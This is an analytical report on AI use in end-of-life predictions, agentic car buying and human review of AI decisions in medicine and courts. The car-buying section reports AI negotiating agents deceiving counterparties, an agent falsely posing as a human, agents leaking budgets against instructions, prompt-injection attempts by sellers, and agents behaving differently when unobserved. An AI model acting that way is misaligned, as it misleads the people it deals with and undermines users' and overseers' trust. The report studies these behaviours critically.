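Earp and colleagues want the predictor to be optional and relatives and doctors to remain responsible for the decision. That formally protects the husband's role, but critics worry that a family will find it hard to disagree with a numerical prediction. Relatives may also welcome the predictor, because many find it very stressful to feel solely responsible for whether someone lives.

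It is also unclear what the system should predict. Suppose a man wants to live but would refuse a life-saving drip because he is terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues think the predictor should follow his deeper values and recommend the drip. This is plausible, but it makes the accuracy figures less relevant. The tests compare predictions with what people choose, so a system that predicted his refusal would count as accurate even though, on this view, it gave the wrong advice.

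### Old words and new illnesses

A patient may have written "I'd never want to live like that" while healthy and upset after visiting a friend in a nursing home, and may feel differently once ill. Nine of the 15 people who used ACPAgent revised at least one stated preference over the five scenarios, even though they were only imagining the illnesses. Social media posts have the further problem that people write them for an audience.

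Earp and colleagues reply that advance directives also go out of date, and that people try to make a good impression in those too. They would let patients choose in advance which data a predictor uses, and these could include messages from the last few weeks. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers an old directive, but recent messages about work and holidays may reveal little about how someone would feel about a ventilator. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that current designs neglect the setting, timing and relationships involved in real decisions. After a severe brain injury, for example, the outlook can change over days, and a family may need to reconsider its decision each time.

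### Other people's reasons

Suppose 90% of people with a patient's age, education and religion would refuse antibiotics in his condition. This is evidence about what he would want, but not about why, and he might resent having his treatment depend on statistics about his religion. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents using such group data as a threat to autonomy. It also rejects a personalized model, because if the patient's files contain clear evidence of his wishes, people can read it for themselves, and if they don't, the model has little personal information to use.

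Earp and colleagues answer the complaint about reasons by saying that it helps to know whether a grandfather wants treatment, even if nobody knows why. They also imagine a model citing a 1990 email in which a man told a friend he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. The example partly supports the critics, because the email would be just as useful without the prediction. But a family is unlikely to find it among 30 years of messages without help. A tool that found such passages and showed them in context would avoid much of the objection, and relatives could judge whether the man meant what he wrote.

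### When the average answer wins

Earp and colleagues report that Starke and Jox, who helped build the Swiss predictor, fear a personalized language model could fall back on the most common view in its original training data. If it phrased that view as the patient would, a grieving family might find it hard to doubt. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that developers can test for and fix.

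Overall accuracy would be a poor test of an AI that predicts patients' choices. In a national survey cited by Shalowitz and colleagues, 75% of American adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose that 75 of 100 such patients would refuse treatment and 25 would want it, and that relatives are right 68% of the time about both groups.

| | Relatives decide | Always predict refusal |
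|---|---|---|
| Treated against their wishes | 24 | 0 |
| Allowed to die against their wishes | 8 | 25 |
| Total errors | 32 | 25 |

The predictor is more accurate, at 75%, but it more than triples the number of people who die despite wanting treatment. All its mistakes affect people with unusual values, such as members of a religious group that opposes withdrawing life support. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for patients who disagree with the majority.

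### Asking before it is too late

Funer and Hempeler would rather use AI to help people record their wishes while they still can. A chatbot could ask the teacher how she would feel about losing her speech, explain both treatments and help her write down her answer. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write directives. They are open to combining the two ideas, so that a predictor drafts a directive and the person corrects it.

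A draft that a patient has read and approved is much closer to her own choice than a prediction made after she has lost consciousness is. But reading the draft could also change her mind, as ACPAgent's reasons seem to have done in nine cases. Those participants may have reconsidered their first answers and found them wrong, or they may have given in to a fluent argument. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the draft, and again a few weeks later, would help show which happened.

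Hospitals would still have to follow the directive. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time.

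## Can an AI agent buy a car in its user's interest?

Someone who lets an AI agent buy a car may not notice a mistake until the car is in the driveway, whereas a patient can correct a draft directive long before anyone acts on it. To buy the car, the agent has to find out what the buyer needs, search for cars, compare them, bargain, check the fees and the loan, and commit the money. An early mistake can ruin all the later steps. For example, if the agent doesn't find out that the car must hold a child's wheelchair, it may negotiate a big discount and still waste the buyer's money on a car that won't hold it.

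### Agents already in use

CarEdge launched its negotiating agent in July 2025 and had over 2,000 paying customers by September (Smith, 2025, *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle*). A month's access costs $40. The company's chief executive, Zach Shefska, told Smith that the agent saves users an average of more than $1,000 and about five hours of messages. The trade publication CDG News has since reported that CarEdge's agents have taken part in over 100,000 negotiations with people.

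Buyers can also use a general-purpose agent. Reece (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison on Clawdbot, an agent that bought a car for AJ Stuyvenberg by bargaining with several dealers over email.

Chris Hudson, the general manager of Mark Miller Subaru in Salt Lake City, had a CarEdge agent negotiate with his own sales staff without telling them. They spent four hours on the negotiation. Hudson then built an agent for the dealership, and by May 2026 it had sold a car to a buyer's agent. Hudson told CDG News that this was the first such sale he knew of and that a few more had followed, though a person may step in afterward to answer questions about financing.

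Hudson also estimated that deals between two agents make up about half a percent of car sales. This is hard to reconcile with his claim to have made the first such deal, because half a percent of new-car sales in the US would be tens of thousands of cars a year. He may have been thinking of sales in which only the buyer uses an agent. But dealers do seem interested. In October, *Salt Lake car dealership develops original AI concierge, saving trip to store* (Oguinye, 2026) reported on another such project.

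None of this shows that an agent can handle a whole purchase. In *Can AI Negotiate a Car Deal for Me?* (April 2026), Shefska wrote that AI is good at research, emails and checking a dealer's arithmetic, but that many dealers hang up on AI voices or refuse to bargain with them. It also can't sit in the dealership's finance office and keep refusing extras. He recommends that a person handle the phone calls and the signing. CarEdge sells that service too, so it profits if buyers take his advice, but he is also admitting the limits of a product he sells.

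### What does a discount prove?

In *AI Is Poised To Change How We Buy Cars*, Shefska describes a customer named Thomas who wanted a Honda Accord. While Thomas was at work, his agent exchanged 13 messages with a dealer and brought the total price down from $38,180 to $36,900. CarEdge counts this as a saving of $1,280.

But Thomas might not have paid $38,180 without the agent. Dealers expect people to haggle, and he could have asked several of them for a better price himself. What he gained in money is:

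gain = price he would have paid alone − price the agent got − fee

| Price Thomas would have paid alone | Gain after the $40 fee |
|---|---|
| $38,180 | $1,240 |
| $37,500 | $560 |
| $37,000 | $60 |
| $36,700 | −$240 |

If he would have negotiated the price down to $37,000 alone, the agent saved him $100, or $60 after its $40 fee. The five hours he may have saved would probably matter more to him than the money, so the service could still be worth $40 as a convenience, even if it doesn't get much better prices.

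The dealer also controls the first quote. If agents regularly talked dealers down by $1,000, dealers could add $1,000 to their opening quotes. CarEdge could then report the same savings while its customers paid as much as they would have without an agent. Sticker prices are no better as a baseline. Smith mentions a customer who said he got a Corvette for $5,000 below sticker, but we can't tell from that what other buyers were paying for the same car.

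Even the basic facts of these examples can be uncertain. 6abc reported that one deal settled at $35,800, but Smith gave the final price of what appears to be the same deal as $35,600. The $200 difference is twice what the agent would have saved Thomas if he could have negotiated a price of $37,000 on his own.

Nobody can observe what Thomas would have paid without the agent, just as nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A randomized trial could instead give the agent to half of a group of shoppers and compare what the two halves paid for similar cars, including any extras they accepted at the dealership. The savings CarEdge advertises don't come from a comparison like this.

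### Finding out what the buyer needs

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents on trades of real belongings. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then traded on the employees' behalf without checking back with them, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

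One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but the agent lacked the information that he had no use for a second one. An agent could similarly buy another sedan for a user who praises her old one, even though she is expecting her third child and may need a larger car.

Asking more questions would help, but the choice of questions can also steer the buyer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this risk with simulated shoppers. Suppose an agent asks whether the buyer might ever want to tow a trailer, but never asks how much she can spend on fuel. She answers honestly, and the agent recommends a large SUV. A reviewer who compared the recommendation only with her answers would find nothing wrong.

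Companies may have a reason to choose questions this way. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the AI search company Perplexity ran "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions", which it has reportedly phased out.

### Searching and comparing

A request for a family car under $36,000 may match hundreds of listings. An agent can read them all, but experiments have found that a longer list can lead to worse choices.

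Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of businesses. The customers wanted Mexican food or a contractor. Each customer's benefit from a purchase was:

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. A customer who needs outdoor seating and doesn't get it therefore loses the full price of the meal, however low. This measure suits the wheelchair example fairly well, except that the family could resell the car.

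When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, some models did almost as well as possible. They did worse with an ordinary search tool, and worse still when it returned more results. In one version of the market, increasing the number of results from three to 100 cut customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it could do.

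Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. They also accepted the first offer far too readily, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. A car dealer whose chatbot answers in two seconds could beat one whose salesperson sends a better price an hour later. Buyers could reduce this problem by having the agent collect offers until a deadline and then compare them.

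These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may search better. Researchers can test an agent for such weaknesses without agreeing on which product is best. This is useful for cars, since the best one depends on who will drive it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduced a mock online store in which researchers randomly change what an agent sees and measure how its purchases change. If moving a minivan to the top of the page makes an agent more likely to buy it, the agent is responding to something that doesn't matter to any family.

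### Bargaining with a stronger agent

If both sides use agents, the result may depend on whose agent is better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over real products, including cars, electronics and homes. The researchers gave both agents the retail price. They also gave the buyer's agent the user's budget and the seller's agent an estimate of what the product had cost the seller.

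When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than buyers who also used DeepSeek-R1. On a $36,000 purchase, 2% would be $720. The figure for cars could be different, because the homes were so expensive that they dominate this average. Sellers could lose more by using a weak agent, earning up to 14% less.

The seller's choice of model generally affected the price more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buying models, compared with 14.9 points between selling models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. A car buyer might therefore gain more by finding a dealer with a weak agent than by paying for a better agent.

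In Anthropic's market, model quality made a large difference relative to the prices, which averaged about $20. The company ran the market four times and, in two of the runs, randomly gave some people its smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of its then-best, Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus paid $2.45 less as a buyer and got $2.68 more as a seller. The same person bought a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Nobody knows the going rate for a colleague's broken bike, but someone buying a new car can get quotes for the same car from several dealers, so these gaps probably wouldn't carry over to new cars.

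The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had bought and sold for them. Some of them may have liked the items better, but users' satisfaction is still weak evidence that an agent bargains well. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

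### Budgets

Agents can also exceed the buyer's budget. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the share of cases in which they did so ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o mini to 11.76% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so buyers with the least to spend were most at risk.

Generous budgets caused the opposite problem, with some agents paying more than the retail price. This often happened because the seller asked for the budget and the agent revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary. If a car's list price is $33,000 and the agent says it can spend $36,000, the dealer has little reason to ask for less than $35,000. The stronger models in the study, including GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, didn't overpay in this way, so today's leading models may not either.

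Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with larger budgets won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. They suggest that agents stop bargaining once a price is within budget. This may be true, but part of the gap would arise anyway, because an agent with a low budget can accept only a large discount.

A buyer can guard against both problems by giving the agent a target below her real limit, so that it can't reveal the limit, and having her bank or payment app enforce the limit.

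### Fees and loans

Shefska gives the example of a Nissan Rogue in Florida that a dealer seemed to be advertising for $32,415. When asked, the dealer quoted $34,239 before tax and other fees. An agent that compared only advertised prices would favor the dealers who leave the most out of them. CarEdge's agents ask for the full price, and the company records which dealers add charges such as $399 for filling the tires with nitrogen. An agent may be better at this than most people, since it can ask ten dealers the same question and press each one for a complete answer.

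Dealers' chatbots can give unreliable figures. Kern, in *When a Car Dealership Chatbot Makes Promises the Seller Won’t Keep*, warns that a quoted price may depend on discounts the buyer can't claim, and that an offer for an old car may be based on a condition nobody has checked. The Autopian reported that a chatbot at a BMW dealership in Toronto offered to buy back a customer's 2021 X3, and that the dealership at first refused to honor the offer. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, considered the offer reasonable. Whether or not such a deal is legally binding, a buyer's agent shouldn't turn down other offers until someone at the dealership has confirmed the chatbot's figures in writing.

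The loan can matter more than the price. Suppose a family borrows $30,000 at 7% interest.

| Length of loan | Monthly payment | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $594 | About $35,640 |
| 7 years | $453 | About $38,030 |

If the buyer has said only that she wants payments under $500 a month, an agent would choose the seven-year loan, which would add about $2,400 in interest, nearly twice Thomas's advertised saving. The longer loan may still be right for a family that can't afford $594 a month, but the agent should explain the extra interest and let the buyer choose.

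Buyers can also lose money in the finance office, where staff sell extras such as protective coatings and maintenance plans. Shefska estimates that the average buyer of a new car loses $2,000 to $3,000 there. He sells help with this problem, so the figure may be high. But even half as much would cancel most or all of a typical discount, and the buyer would face the salesperson without the agent that negotiated that discount.

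### Who else pays the agent?

A skilled agent may still serve someone other than the buyer. CarEdge charges the buyer for its agent, which gives it a reason to serve her well. It also discloses that it may earn a commission when readers compare car insurance through a partner, and says that this doesn't influence its articles. A service that took commissions from dealers would have a more serious conflict of interest. If one dealer paid it $500 per sale and another paid nothing but charged $300 less for the same car, the service would earn more by sending the buyer to the more expensive dealer.

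*TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel agents, points out that companies test changes to their chatbots by checking whether more people book. That wouldn't show whether the chatbot serves customers better, because bookings can rise either when it finds better hotels or when it gets better at selling hotels that pay a high commission. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to compare each recommendation with the best option available to that customer.

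Advertising creates a similar conflict. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Salvi and colleagues, notes that language models are expensive to run and that major companies are already testing sponsored content in AI conversations. In two experiments with 2,012 people, participants selected randomly chosen e-books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books had ordinary placement in search results.

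It is less clear whether this harmed anyone. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* notes that participants could also keep their book or take $1 instead, and that the results didn't show that those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot valued their books significantly less. But an e-book is a small purchase. A chatbot equally persuasive about cars could leave a family with years of payments on a car they wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

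Proposals for sharing advertising money could make an agent less loyal to its user. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) considers how websites could survive if agents read pages instead of people. Chatbot companies could take a share of the revenue for showing a site's advertisements, or the law could require them to show the advertisements in return for access. Either might keep car review sites in business, but the first would pay the company behind a buyer's agent to show her advertisements.

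Even an agent whose maker has no such deals has to shop on websites that have them. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested a version of GPT-5.6 in a simulated store. When the store had no sponsored products, the model bought the best product every time. When the store's preferred products appeared in labeled slots near the top of the results, the rate fell to 63.3%. In another test, moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised its sales from 0 to 48 in 60 attempts.

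*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* describes work by Allouah and colleagues that seems to conflict with this. They found that shopping agents avoid products labeled "Sponsored" and favor those the platform endorses. The studies used different stores and probably different models. The sponsored slots in *CAVEAT* were also near the top of the page, which may help a product more than the label hurts it. Either way, the agent is reacting to how the store presents a product as well as to whether it suits the buyer.

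Sellers can also try to influence agents directly. Bansal and colleagues tested how agents responded to false credentials, invented reviews, frightening claims about competitors and text disguised as instructions. They reported weaknesses across the models. A buyer's agent should therefore check a dealer's claims elsewhere and never follow instructions in anything the dealer writes.

Labeling advertisements solves only part of the problem. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* argues that an answer can be accurate and balanced and still push someone toward a product. For example, suggesting that a buyer read the reviews before buying a minivan is sensible advice, unless a review site is paying for the suggestion. So a buyer needs to know which listings are advertisements and who pays the company behind her agent.

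### Bluffing and lying to the dealer

Loyalty to the buyer doesn't justify everything an agent might do to get a lower price. Keeping her budget private is clearly acceptable, since dealers don't reveal their costs either. But inventing a rival offer or hiding crash damage to her trade-in is lying about a fact the dealer may rely on.

Bluffing is harder to judge. Suppose the agent writes that the buyer can't go above $35,000, when her limit is $36,000. Salespeople hear such claims every day and probably don't take them literally or feel cheated by them. But the buyer may not want anyone to bluff for her, so the agent should at least ask. And if a company's agents bluffed in 100,000 negotiations, dealers would learn to ignore what buyers said about their limits, and would be less likely to believe a family that really couldn't pay more.

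Current models mislead when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested five models on cheap groceries rather than cars. In some rounds, one agent knew both the buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum, while the other knew only its own limit. A language model rated the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even at its own expense), with 2 meaning that it withheld information without lying.

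All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the rating for statements that are misleading but technically true. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted $1.29 for the rice it was selling but called $1.95 a "fair price". A second model that rated the same conversations found outright lies more often than the first, so the exact scores are uncertain. The less-informed agents were also somewhat too trusting, which should worry a buyer whose agent faces a misleading dealer.

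Misleading the other side didn't win better deals. The better-informed agents did worse than their uninformed opponents, partly because those opponents opened with bolder offers. On this evidence, a buyer would lose little by insisting that the agent be honest.

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to maximize its own profit, it got better prices but became less honest, although nothing in the training rewarded deception. Its honesty score fell by about a third of a point when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 points when they trained it as a seller. In one version, the trained seller got buyers to pay, on average, more than their own maximum.

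The trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared when the agents could exchange offers but not messages, so it depended on what the buyer wrote. This doesn't prove that all of the advantage came from deception, and a larger model might respond differently. But a company that trained its agent only to win discounts could make it dishonest without meaning to, and its customers would see only the lower prices.

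An agent can often get the same result honestly. If it has contacted ten dealers, it can quote the best real offer to the other nine instead of inventing one.

An agent can also mislead people about what it is. Hudson could choose to spend four hours of his own staff's time on an experiment, but salespeople at other dealerships haven't agreed to negotiate with a machine. Shefska says some dealers refuse to deal with AI callers or quote them inflated prices, which gives companies a reason to hide that they are using one. An agent may not need to announce itself in every email, but it shouldn't pose as a person. One of Anthropic's agents did this for no benefit when it explained a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home.

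### Permission to spend

Even an honest agent that understands its user's tastes needs to know when it may spend her money. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) studies this with shopping agents that can recommend a product, shortlist it, put it in a cart, go to checkout or buy it. Some of the agents' instructions push them toward buying by saying that the user wants the purchase completed and doesn't want to be interrupted unless it's truly necessary.

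The study adds a second, cheaper model as a check. This model receives the shopper's stated concern and the product information, but not the instruction to finish the purchase. If it finds the information insufficient to justify buying, the agent can at most ask the user to confirm. Suppose a father has said that his daughter's folded wheelchair must fit in the trunk, and a listing gives the trunk's volume but not the width of its opening. The agent might buy the car because he asked it not to bother him. The second model wouldn't receive that request and would find that the listing doesn't establish whether the wheelchair fits, so the agent could at most ask him to confirm.

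A spending limit wouldn't catch this mistake, because the wrong car can cost less than the right one. Watching the agent's first few messages wouldn't catch it either if the agent behaves differently once it is left alone. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) examines how a user's presence affects the way an agent negotiates.

The second model can check only the concerns the user has mentioned, so the agent should always ask the user before committing money to a purchase as large as a car. Asking first would have kept Anthropic's employee from ending up with a second snowboard. The agent's message could be short, giving the exact car, the full price, the total cost of the loan and whatever the agent has assumed about the family.

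## Does human review make an AI's decisions trustworthy, and who answers for them?

Asking a buyer to confirm a $36,000 purchase protects her only if she reads the message and can tell when something is wrong. The same is true when a doctor approves an AI's prescription or a judge reads a suggested sentence. People usually want human review because a reviewer may catch the AI's errors, may know something the AI doesn't, and can be held responsible for the decision. Review can serve one of these purposes and fail at the others. A doctor who signs 200 prescription renewals an hour is responsible for all of them but will catch few mistakes.

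The best evidence on whether review works comes from medicine, because researchers can often establish the right diagnosis and then see what doctors do when the AI gets it wrong.

### Errors that doctors let through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own information should have raised doubt. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.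 If the bad advice did no harm in the other three cases, it must have lowered scores by about 28 points in the three cases with errors.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial in which about 70% of doctors used the AI's advice, although they didn't have to. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that doctors would do better without it. The advice also contained far more errors than a good system would make. Rare errors do less harm overall, but they may be harder to notice, because a doctor who has seen 200 correct answers in a row has little reason to doubt the next one.

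When a doctor and an AI make the same mistake, the AI isn't always to blame. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis an estimated 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it, and the difference could be due to chance. Overall, the AI raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool, and the doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up, so the benefit in a real clinic may be smaller.

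Pathologists made the same kind of shared mistake in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). In 120 assessments where the AI displayed a wrong diagnosis, their final answer matched it 93 times. But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist's diagnosis without the AI had also been wrong, so the AI can have misled them in at most 12. The AI was clearly useful, since 477 of the 5,264 assessments made with it changed from wrong to right. But the pathologists were poor at checking it, and reached the right answer in only 26 of the 120 assessments where it was wrong. Even careful review gives patients little protection when the reviewer has trouble with the same cases the AI gets wrong.

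Warnings can help with automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal that combined accuracy ratings from three language models. The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others. But the researchers had inserted the errors, and the other models might miss a mistake they share with ChatGPT.

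Explanations are less promising. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with pictures explaining them. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. A doctor with a long queue of renewals at the end of a shift faces much the same conditions.

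### Correct advice that doctors reject

Reviewers also fail to follow good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of Penda Health's AI tool at 16 clinics in Kenya. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious kind of alert, and rated its advice safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases.

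The experts weren't in the room, so they may not have known that a patient couldn't afford a test or had refused a drug. But if even half of their criticisms were fair, clinicians were wasting a lot of good advice. This may be one reason the tool didn't significantly reduce treatment failures, although only about 2% of patients in either group had one, which left little room for improvement.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. When they disagreed with the AI, they were right in 379 of the 395 cases where they switched to its answer, but in only 33 of the 104 where they rejected it. Professors rejected the AI's answer more often than junior doctors did, and were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it.

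To judge human review as a whole, we have to compare the number of errors it corrects with the number of correct answers it changes to wrong ones. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* provides the figures for this comparison in Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They work out roughly as follows.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
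|---|---|---|
| Examiner's final answer was right | 69% | 5% |
| Examiner's final answer was wrong | 16% | 10% |

The AI alone would have been right in about 85% of cases, whereas the examiners who saw its suggestions were right in about 74%. Per 100 cases, they avoided 5 of the AI's errors and added 16 of their own. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with.

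This problem gets worse as AI improves. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2 of 100 cases. If a reviewer catches one of those errors but wrongly rejects about two of the 98 correct answers, about three errors remain instead of two. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors using AI did better than doctors using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

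The two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious, though. A patient whose doctor wrongly refuses to renew a blood-pressure tablet may have to wait a few days for an appointment, but one whose doctor wrongly approves a blood thinner could bleed to death. A reviewer who can only send cases for a closer look, and can't substitute her own answer, may therefore do more good than the number of errors suggests.

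### What the reviewer knows

Review is most valuable when the reviewer has information of her own. The few judges who overrode a risk score well seem to have paid more attention to defendants' mental health and drug use. A doctor who calls the man renewing his lisinopril might learn that his own doctor told him to stop taking it, which she couldn't learn from the chatbot's notes.

Even a reviewer with better information may not use it well. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians an AI that wrongly labelled some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a drug and others as not. The physicians treated a series of patients and saw results showing that the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the words of the paper's subtitle, they struggled "to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions". Similarly, a doctor might dismiss a patient's report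 of dizziness because the AI has already called the case routine.

One possible safeguard is to have the reviewer write down her own view before she sees the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the AI's opinion came first or second, so a reviewer who forms her own view first can still benefit from the AI's advice. Working in this order takes more time, which matters if the AI was meant to save the doctor from considering every case.

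### What checking a sample can catch

Reviewing every decision is expensive, so the last phase of Utah's renewal pilot calls for doctors to check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month, 10 of them harmful, and doctors check a random 10%. On average, the sample will include one harmful renewal, and the other nine will reach patients unreviewed.

The doctors may also miss every harmful renewal. Each one has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. In roughly one month out of three, the doctors would report no errors even though ten patients had received a harmful prescription.

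This assumes that the doctor always recognizes a harmful renewal when she sees one. If f is the share of renewals she checks and c is the chance that she recognizes a harmful one, the chance of finding none of the ten is approximately:

(1 − f × c)¹⁰

| Share checked | Doctor recognizes every harmful renewal | Doctor recognizes half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 78% |
| 10% | 35% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.1% |

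The pathologists reached the right answer in only 22% of the cases where their AI was wrong. If a doctor checked 10% of renewals and did no better than the pathologists, the doctor would find no errors in about 80% of months.

Sampling is more likely to reveal a problem over longer periods. After three months, the AI in the example would have issued 30 harmful renewals, and a doctor who recognized every harmful renewal she reviewed would have only a 4% chance of having found none. After a year, she would almost certainly have discovered the problem, but about 108 harmful renewals would have gone unreviewed. Sampling is therefore useful for finding out how often a system fails, but it does little to protect the patients affected.

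Doctors can catch more harmful renewals by choosing which cases to check. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners or for patients who take many drugs, and these include eight of the ten harmful ones. If the doctors used all 100 checks on this group, they would examine half of it and find four harmful renewals on average instead of one. They should still check some of the other renewals at random to look for dangers they hadn't thought of.

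The timing of the review also matters. If a doctor checks a renewal only after it has gone out, the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks by then, though the doctor could still stop the next refill.

### When review undoes consistency

One reason to use an AI is that it can treat similar cases alike, but human review can bring back the differences between people's judgments. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists in a large US hospital system as they examined 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. These differences persisted after five years of using the AI. Some radiologists may have seen harder cases, but a patient's diagnosis probably depended partly on which radiologist was working that day.

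The radiologists as a group rejected 30% of flagged clots in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. A hospital that saw only the rising agreement could easily mistake automation bias for justified confidence.

Suppose a sentencing program suggests five years for each of two men who committed the same robbery. One judge accepts the suggestion, but the other thinks all robbers deserve more and gives eight years. The second man can complain, as he could have without the program, that his sentence depended on which judge he got. But if both men had acted under threat and the program ignored this, removing the judges' power to override it would give both men the same unjust sentence.

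A court could deal with this by requiring judges to explain overrides in writing and by looking for reasons that apply to other defendants. If one judge notices that the program ignores threats, the court should have the program corrected for all defendants. A complete list of permitted reasons would be too rigid, though, because judges need to respond to facts that nobody foresaw.

### Courts: bans, safeguards and immunity

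India's Supreme Court has proposed rules that would forbid AI to decide cases. The draft of June 3, 2026, as Bakshi (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*, would also ban AI scores for the risk of reoffending or fleeing, for bail eligibility and for witnesses' credibility. Judges could still use AI for legal research, translation and summaries, usually with prior approval, and they alone would be accountable for their decisions. Under these rules, an Indian court couldn't use the PSA, but it could use a chatbot like Pakistan's JudgeGPT to find precedents.

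According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*, the draft regulations were open for public comment until July 15, so the final rules may differ.

The line between assisting and deciding would be hard to enforce. If an AI summary of a drug courier's file left out the gang's threat to her daughter, it could add years to her sentence even if it didn't recommend a sentence. The draft requires people to verify AI output before using it, but lets an officer skip verification if the officer records the reasons in writing. Someone harmed by a prohibited use could seek relief, but from the same court that had used the AI.

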